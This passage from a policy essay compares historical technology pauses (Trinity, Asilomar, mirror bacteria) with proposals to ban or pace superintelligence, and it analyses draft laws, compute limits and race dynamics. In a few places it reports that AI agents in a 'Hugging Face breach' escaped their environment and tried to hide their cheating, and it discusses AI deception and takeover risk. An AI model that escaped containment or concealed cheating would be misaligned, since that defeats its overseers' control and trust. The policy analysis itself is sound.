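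Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, took this risk seriously. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him years later, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, odds of three in a million meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists, later objected that probability was irrelevant because ignition was impossible.

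The best-known calculation is in a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. The report dates from August 1946, after the Trinity test, although Häggström tells the story as if they had written it before. The people at Trinity relied on earlier work, which was probably similar.

The reaction can keep going only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the air. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately overstated the gains by assuming about the highest rate that the size of the nuclei would allow. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest above about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature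 would have taken roughly 1,500 tonnes of nuclear fuel used with perfect efficiency, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

A calculation like this can settle a great deal because it applies to any bomb of a feasible size, whoever builds it, and errors in the inputs matter less when the authors have chosen inputs that overstate the danger. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory confirmed that neither the air nor the sea could burn in this way. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

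But the 1946 calculation could not prove that nothing had been overlooked. The paper allowed that there might be "some other less simple mode of burning" and ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The calculation could not rule out mistakes either. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to explode with a force of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout made Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen ill.

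Physics also could not settle who was entitled to take the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the question with civilian leaders. In 1946, before an underwater test, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman warned that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He feared an explosion of the sea less than a public backlash against science if people learned how casually scientists had treated the possibility.

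Igniting the atmosphere would certainly have meant ruin, but the test did not meet the condition that nobody has a reassuring estimate. If the earlier calculations were as good as the 1946 report, the fear of ignition was not enough reason to cancel the test. Whether to build the bomb at all was a separate question. Germany had surrendered in May, so the alternative was no longer slavery under the Nazis. Teller wrote that October that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, which calculations about nitrogen could not address.

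### The recombinant DNA pause

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread among people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

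In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would add DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. They asked only for careful thought about a third kind, which would add ordinary animal DNA. They acknowledged that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated.

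In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The safest work needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed special laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

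The institutes later relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. In 1978 scientists used altered bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that worried Berg and his colleagues.

This doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, since nobody could have known the outcome in 1974 and the delay was short. But a permanent ban would have been a mistake even given what people knew then, because researchers could limit the danger without one. The hazard differed between experiments, so they could match the containment to each experiment, start with the safer ones, and use the results to judge the others.

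The pause was unusually easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and scientists who broke the pause could not have published their results without revealing it. These conditions did not prevent secret work. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and during the same decade the Soviet Union built up a large hidden programme that used genetic engineering to develop them, although it had signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons.

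### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, and nobody knows how to make one yet. Most estimates of the time until someone could make one range from 10 to 30 years.

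Other organisms might be unable to stop a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded that a mirror bacterium would probably evade many of these defences. They could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary.

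The warning carries extra weight because some of its 38 authors had hoped to make mirror life themselves. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that George Church, a geneticist who signed the warning, had earlier helped promote mirror life in a book as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. That isolation now looks like the source of the danger, because other organisms could not infect or digest mirror life and so would not keep it under control. According to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and another author, said the group had spent several years hoping to find a fatal flaw in its reasoning and had failed.

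Other scientists think they have found reasons to doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, says that they would compete badly with natural bacteria and would not survive well. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror-image molecules provoked strong immune responses, and he expects several common antibiotics to work. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, agree about some antibiotics but reply that these drugs normally work alongside the patient's immune system, and that nobody could treat a whole ecosystem. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussion of the risks, but the point about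 ecosystems is hard to dispute.

Containment, which made Asilomar's rules possible, offers much less protection against mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to high-risk pathogens, mostly by accident. If 50 laboratories kept mirror bacteria and each had a 0.2% chance per year of letting some escape, the chance of at least one escape over 20 years would be about 86%. Doctors can usually contain an outbreak of an ordinary disease, but if the warning is right, one escaped population of mirror bacteria could be permanent.

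Abstaining from creating mirror organisms seems to sacrifice little, because most of the benefits come from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids and lasts longer in the body because enzymes have trouble breaking it down. Chemists make such molecules without a mirror organism. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, whereas mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous".

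Abstaining from mirror life would mean losing some benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Japan where a speaker estimated the economic value of mirror drugs and materials and argued that synthesising mirror life would greatly speed up their development. But faster development is a weak reason to proceed when the possible harm is so large.

Mirror bacteria therefore meet the conditions for abstention better than the other cases. The harm could be global and irreversible, there is a specific mechanism for it, and no one has shown that the risk is small. People can get most of the benefits in safer ways, and no less drastic protection seems adequate. Abstaining also creates no obvious danger, because nobody has described a catastrophe that only mirror bacteria could prevent. The weakest point is that the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Scientists can improve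 this evidence without making the organism, by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

People who hold the incident view can support this ban without changing their minds about AI, since it would remove one means of causing extinction. The ban may also become more urgent as AI improves. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports Amodei's argument that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

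As late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*. The signatories of the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders have promised not to fund such work. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for an international forum to set red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium.

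The strongest government action so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which took effect on 20 July and bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It does not forbid privately funded work or restrict most purely computational research. Forbidding privately funded work would require a new law. There was still no binding global ban after a conference in Singapore in late September.

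Scientists who support a ban on mirror life disagree about what else it should cover. Some would allow a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell part that assembles proteins, because it could make useful molecules outside any cell. Others think it would bring scientists too close to creating mirror life. Oehm argues against setting the limit just before the final bad outcome, because anyone who went even slightly past it would put everyone at risk.

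### Where the comparisons with superintelligence fail

The same questions get rather different answers for superintelligence:

| | Trinity test | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people separate the hazard from the technology? | No, but a calculation could rule the hazard out | Mostly, by type of experiment | Not from the organism, but useful molecules don't require it | Disputed |
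| Would the harm be irreversible? | Yes | Possibly, in the worst cases | Probably, once established in the wild | Yes, if people lost control for good |
| What would abstaining cost? | A weapon, and any effect it had on the war | New medicines and basic research | A possible shortcut to some drugs and materials | Possibly very large gains in health and wealth |
| Who would have to agree? | One government | At first, a small number of laboratories | Every laboratory that becomes able to do it | The leading companies and their governments, and others as costs fall |
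| Could others see a breach? | The explosion, but not the preparations | Through publications, but not in secret programmes | Perhaps not until too late | Large data centres, but not easily what happens inside them |

Häggström compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's statement about GPT-4, and the wording is similar, but the evidence is not. Konopinski and his colleagues had a limit that held for every feasible bomb, whereas OpenAI had tests of one model. A comparable result for superintelligence would have to show that any AI, however it is designed, will have too little of something it needs to take over. Nobody has such a result. AI developers do have an advantage over the scientists at Trinity. Burning air would have given no warning, whereas developers may see signs of trouble in weaker systems, although this helps only if they are willing to stop.

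Asilomar is the most attractive precedent for people who want AI to continue under supervision. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Such levels work well when a system's hazards are limited and developers can test for them. But a weakened bacterium cannot look for faults in its laboratory, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face breach found their own way out. The biologists of 1974 also gave up very little by waiting, while an AI company that stops for seven months may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that doesn't.

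Rivalry affects mirror bacteria much less. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States commit to not developing them, even if it suspects others are. It also recommends working with China and warns against secrecy, which would encourage the competition that everyone needs to avoid. This advice makes sense because a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first. By contrast, a government that suspects a rival of building superintelligence may believe, rightly or wrongly, that having its own would protect it.

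Mirror bacteria and superintelligence are most alike in their timing. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists, after which prevention may be impossible, and people who hold the technology view think the same about superintelligence. But most biologists can stay well away from mirror bacteria without giving up much, because a mirror-image drug works no better as part of a living cell. AI models generally do become more useful as they become more capable, so the further below superintelligence a limit is set, the more benefits people give up.

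## What exactly would be given up

People who want to abstain from advanced AI have to specify what counts as advanced. A limit just short of superintelligence would rule out little, but developers might cross it without noticing. A much lower limit would be safer, but would rule out a lot of AI that people want.

A limit on advanced AI can apply to four main things: a result (superintelligence itself), certain traits of an AI system, an activity such as letting AI do AI research, or an input, usually the computing power used for training. People fear the result, but it is hard to check in advance whether a system will reach it. Computing power is much easier to check but only loosely related to the danger. Most of the bills and draft treaties of the past year therefore combine several limits.

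### Superintelligence itself

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in place until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public was strongly in favour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. It has no legal force, and it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus. That is forgivable in an open letter, but a law would have to be more exact, just as child labour laws had to set an age that campaigners hadn't needed to agree on.

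The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, sets a lower bar. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Most" is much less than the Statement's "essentially all", and it also matters which humans the system has to beat. Suppose a model does better than the average adult at 90 out of 100 kinds of mental work, but better than the leading experts at only 40. Under the bill, it is a superintelligence if compared with the average adult, but not if compared with experts. Under the Statement, it isn't one in either case.

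An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Dropping "match" seems to leave room for AGI. But the gap between AGI and superintelligence may be small, since a machine that matched people at everything could surpass them by running faster or as thousands of copies. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

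The nonprofit ControlAI drafted Britain's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Without comparing machines with people, the bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is a good answer to Mueller's complaint that nobody agrees on what general intelligence is. Oddly, though, whether a system counts as a superintelligence depends partly on how strong the police and the army are, so the same system could become legal as they improved.

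Under all these definitions, a developer can test for a superintelligence only after building one, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. ControlAI's draft deals with this problem by also punishing "reckless disregard" of the risk. Individuals could face up to life imprisonment, and companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But to prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need some earlier sign that the danger was close.

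### Traits and warning signs

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes not building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A program can predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but do nothing else, and a chatbot can discuss any subject but responds only when prompted. A machine with all three traits could do what a capable person does, and so could replace people or compete with them.

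This line would rule out a superintelligent agent well before it could defeat an army, but it would not cover a narrow system that designs pathogens, which could be extremely dangerous without being general. Evaluators could test for the three traits, but autonomy is easy to add later. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions. A workable rule therefore has to cover systems that people could easily make autonomous. Sanders and Casar's early summary had a similar clause covering systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human performance. Without such a clause, Aguirre's line would be easy to evade, but with one, it would probably cover many of the chatbots people already use.

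The American bill has a longer list. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits.

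Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies have already built, which seems right about the wording. The sponsors themselves said in a press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face breach, so it would be hard to argue that current models can't deceive anyone.

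Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs, so he may intend something narrower than the text. A revised bill could fix this by setting a measurable level for each trait, much as road laws forbid driving above a certain speed rather than owning a car that can exceed it. That change would not satisfy every critic. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", though he found parts of the bill defensible.

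ControlAI's more careful draft lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft restricts improving these skills rather than having them, so a company could keep a model that can hack but would have to take precautions against making the next one materially better at it.

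In practice this might still freeze general AI roughly where it is. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws too. The draft therefore requires rules for abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to produce "transferable gains" in a listed skill. Programming, planning and persuasive writing all plausibly qualify, so the effect on general AI would depend heavily on how strict the minister's regulations were.

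Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

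### Letting AI do AI research

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. Because the bill would restrict an activity, it would apply inside a company before any product exists, closing a gap left by rules on use. It would also target the kind of AI development that would give people the least time to react. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing their own research might far exceed human ability within months or a few years.

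A ban on automated AI research alone would not cover a superintelligence that human researchers built in the ordinary way with bigger computers. It would also be hard to distinguish AI that automates research from AI that helps human researchers. Reason notes that the existing American bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Under ControlAI's draft, by contrast, an offence occurs only if an AI determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research without a person having approved them before each important stage.

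A company could meet that test by having one employee approve every experiment its AI agents propose. If the agents proposed 400 experiments a day and the employee had eight hours to approve them, each would get 72 seconds. When the draft defines dangerous skills, it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it doesn't repeat those words for research. An inspector would need to read the company's internal records and judge whether the employee understood what they were approving.

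The loss would be considerable, because the leading companies already rely heavily on AI for this work. Safety work would be affected too, because the draft counts testing and validating AI systems as AI research. A laboratory that let agents run its safety tests unsupervised might therefore be committing a crime. Anyone who hopes that AI will solve the problem of controlling AI will see this as a serious mistake. Scher and colleagues would accept the loss, since they doubt that early AGIs could solve the problem quickly or that anyone could trust them to try.

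### Computing power

Scher and colleagues' own draft agreement, from November 2025, mainly limits an input, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and monitoring, and below that they could train models freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so nobody could train another like it, but people could keep using the existing one. The American bill's temporary pause starts at 10<sup>25</sup>, ten times higher. ControlAI's draft sets no limit on computing power and only requires large suppliers to record who gets it, how much and, as far as they know, what for.

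Inspectors can check this kind of limit because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 500 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone could therefore break the lower limit using only the unmonitored chips the agreement allows, but could hardly break the upper one that way.

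The trouble is that operations don't measure ability. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods reduce the number needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

after which anyone could train it without permission. A single invention can also use up years of this margin at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

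The draft agreement also restricts research into better training methods, even when humans do it. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because the limit would stop working without them. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. Physicists and chemists already work under restrictions on weapons research, but unlike those fields, AI research supplies the software on people's phones.

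The four texts would have quite different effects. This is roughly whether people could build or use five kinds of system under each of them:

| System | 2025 Statement | ControlAI's draft | American bill | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot already on sale that can deceive people | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not a better one | No, on a literal reading | Yes |
| A new general model that takes 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Yes | Only if its makers avoid improving the listed skills | Only if it has none of the listed traits | No |
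| A new model that takes 10<sup>23</sup> operations and only predicts protein shapes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With approval |
| Agents that do AI research without a person approving each stage | Yes | No | No | Not if the work leads towards superintelligence |
| A superintelligence | No | Not if it could overpower the state | No | No |

MIRI's researchers are more worried about extinction than almost anyone in Congress, yet their text would leave more of today's AI in use than the Sanders and Casar bill would, partly because they wrote it in 2025. They warned that once an AI could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. If the leading models have reached that point, as the bill's sponsors believe, then even by MIRI's reasoning, limiting training is no longer enough.

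### Slowing down instead

In September 2026, after an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about extinction, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called instead for "pacing" AI development. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Unlike the four lines, pacing would not require giving up anything in particular, because developers would still build the same systems, only later.

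The claim that pacing achieves nothing is too strong. Suppose that a superintelligence built now would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk would be about 16% if superintelligence arrived in two years, and about 13% if pacing delayed it to four. That reduction matters a great deal, but most of the risk would remain, and Miotti is right that pacing includes no point at which developers must stop if the research goes badly. The gain would also disappear if safety research slowed in step with AI development.

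Miotti adds that ControlAI's approach would spare other AI, including AI for defence, whereas pacing would slow everything. His organisation's British draft doesn't fit this description very well. It treats the independent design of weapons and military robots as a precursor skill, and its prohibitions bind the Crown, so they would also apply to the Ministry of Defence.

### Whether narrow AI would be enough

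Abstention is much easier to accept if the AI that is still allowed can provide most of what people want. The draft agreement makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to use narrow AI to look for cures. There is a reasonable case for relying on narrow AI, since a program that designs drugs doesn't need to be able to negotiate or break into computers. Under the draft agreement, people would also keep the general models they have, which probably have uses no one has found yet.

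Narrow systems work best when someone has already defined the problem and collected a lot of data on it, as scientists had for protein shapes. Ageing involves many interacting processes, and part of the difficulty is working out which questions to ask. A general system could read the research, notice an odd result in another field and plan an experiment to follow it up, whereas narrow systems would leave that work to people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities.

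Getting "most of the benefits" from narrow AI may also mean giving up a lot. In Bostrom's comparison between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one, success raises average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If narrow AI could eventually provide half of that gain, people who cared only about their own life expectancy should still accept a 49% risk of death to get the rest. If it provided 90%, they should accept nearly 10%. It would have to provide about 98% before the acceptable risk fell to Aaronson's 2%. Most supporters of abstention need less from narrow AI, because they want it to help people during a delay, not forever.

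Another possibility is a system that is general and highly intelligent but only gives advice. People would carry out its suggestions, which would be slower but would give them a chance to refuse. This protection is weak if they can't tell good advice from bad. ControlAI's draft would count such a system as acting independently if people only carried out its directions, even though they did the physical work.

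### What the incident view could accept

People who hold the incident view should have little problem with a ban on the result alone, but they object to what else it would stop. If Mueller is right that an all-powerful machine is impossible, a law against building one would never apply to anyone. But Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that because superintelligence has no agreed definition, a ban would stop models from improving at all. He would instead enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and add narrow rules where those laws have gaps.

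The sharpest disagreement is over hacking. Raus and Sanders draw opposite lessons from the Hugging Face breach, and Raus wants businesses to have the latest AI so that they can defend themselves. Defenders look for flaws with the same tools as attackers, so a ban on AI that is better at hacking would hold defenders back too. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may find the flaws first, and that some weapons may never have an adequate defence.

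Agreement is most likely on biological weapons. Few people need an AI that can design a new pathogen by itself, and a ban on building one would remove a specific means of mass killing, as the ban on mirror bacteria would. The British government seems to be looking for measures of roughly this scope. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower action on national security risks.

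## Abstaining alone and abstaining together

A company or government can limit its AI development on its own, or only if its rivals do the same. Supporters of abstention mostly want an agreement that binds everyone. No such agreement exists yet, so a company that fears superintelligence but could build it has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### If others will build it anyway

The usual reason for continuing to build advanced AI is that someone else will build it otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

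People who argue this way sometimes mean that stopping would change nothing, and sometimes that it would make things worse. These can't both be true of the same company, because if rivals would take its place, its work makes no difference and it can't claim to be making AI safer. Amodei makes the bolder claim that Anthropic's existence lowers the risk from the whole industry. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the field.

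Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 20% and falls by a tenth each year as safety research continues. A company that brings superintelligence forward by six months adds about one percentage point to the risk, so its good example has to cut the overall risk by about a twentieth to offset this. That is possible, but nobody has measured either effect. If five companies each carry on because they believe the other four are less careful, at least four of them are wrong. Every company has an interest in thinking well of itself, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

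Stopping alone would allow some extra time for safety research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the same example, six extra months of safety research would lower the risk by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths.

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks a pause like this could increase the risk. In the discussion of Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), he argues that a country can slow down at the most dangerous moment only if it has a lead, and that an early American pause would use up that lead before it was most needed. He compares it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He does support an international agreement.

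A commenter called Larks replied that if one country paused, the other might instead gain a lead large enough to let it be careful. The other country might also pause, having less reason to hurry, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two outcomes were less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close. I don't see how to settle this by reasoning alone, but Larks suggests a useful check: imagining that China credibly paused alone. Americans who would welcome that should ask which of their reasons also apply to an American pause.

 

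Companies have followed each other's example on less demanding measures. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product. OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face breach, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, but it has since released Astra.

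Another reply is moral and doesn't depend on changing what rivals do. A contract killer can't excuse a murder by saying that someone else would have taken the job. If people have a right not to be put at risk of extinction, as Hansson's principle implies, a company can't excuse violating it by saying that its competitors would do the same.

The comparison with a killer is unfair to a company that sincerely hopes to prevent the deaths. Such a company is more like a sober woman who agrees to drive a bus with bad brakes because the only other volunteer is drunk. The passengers might well prefer her at the wheel, but they would also expect her to say loudly that the bus shouldn't leave, and to help anyone who was trying to stop it. If a company builds superintelligence only because others will, it therefore has a strong reason to support a ban that would bind them all. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence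 of Technology*, criticises Amodei on roughly these grounds, for saying that others will go ahead regardless while ruling out most of what might stop them. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", and the belief that the race is inevitable could be self-fulfilling too.

### The most optimistic company decides

Even if every company cared only about the common good, leaving each to decide for itself would be dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, someone will act more often than is best for everyone. The agent who acts is usually the one who has most overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has overvalued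 the item.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence would be a mistake, and that five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%

If each of ten companies independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe and launching it, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. If a launch needed the agreement of three companies out of five, with the same error rate, the chance would be 0.9%. Voting would help much less if the companies relied on the same flawed safety test, because they would then tend to be wrong together.

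Real companies are probably more prone to this error than the example suggests. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that people rise to lead AI companies partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from it.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others with the same information and aims hold back. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, history doesn't clearly support the principle. Dissenters have often been right, and a society where nobody acted without general approval would lose many good ideas. This objection is strong where people can correct a mistake afterwards, but much weaker for superintelligence, since they might not be able to recover from a single bad launch.

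### A race between two states

Governments also care about beating each other, which adds a different problem. In an invented game, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or abstain. Winning scores 10, losing scores −10, and mutual restraint scores 0. A catastrophe subtracts a further 100 from each state's score. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if one state races and 20% if both do. A state that races alone can expect

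10 − 0.15 × 100 = −5

while the one that abstains gets −10 − 15 = −25. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each gets −20. The table also shows the results if the risks are 5% and 10%. Each figure is what a state gets from its own choice.

| Risk with one racer / two racers | Own choice | Rival abstains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 20% | Abstain | 0 | −25 |
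| 15% / 20% | Race | −5 | −20 |
| 5% / 10% | Abstain | 0 | −15 |
| 5% / 10% | Race | 5 | −10 |

At the higher risks, a state that expects its rival to abstain should abstain too, since 0 is better than −5. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. Each state does better by abstaining only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too.

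At the lower risks, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get −10 each, when they would have got 0 each if both had abstained. Trust alone can't solve this, because a state that was certain its rival would abstain would still want to race. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing states that cheat.

The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the lower figures, it will race, and the other, knowing this, will race too, even though it believes the higher ones. A single optimistic government is therefore enough to start the race, much as a launch takes only one optimistic company.

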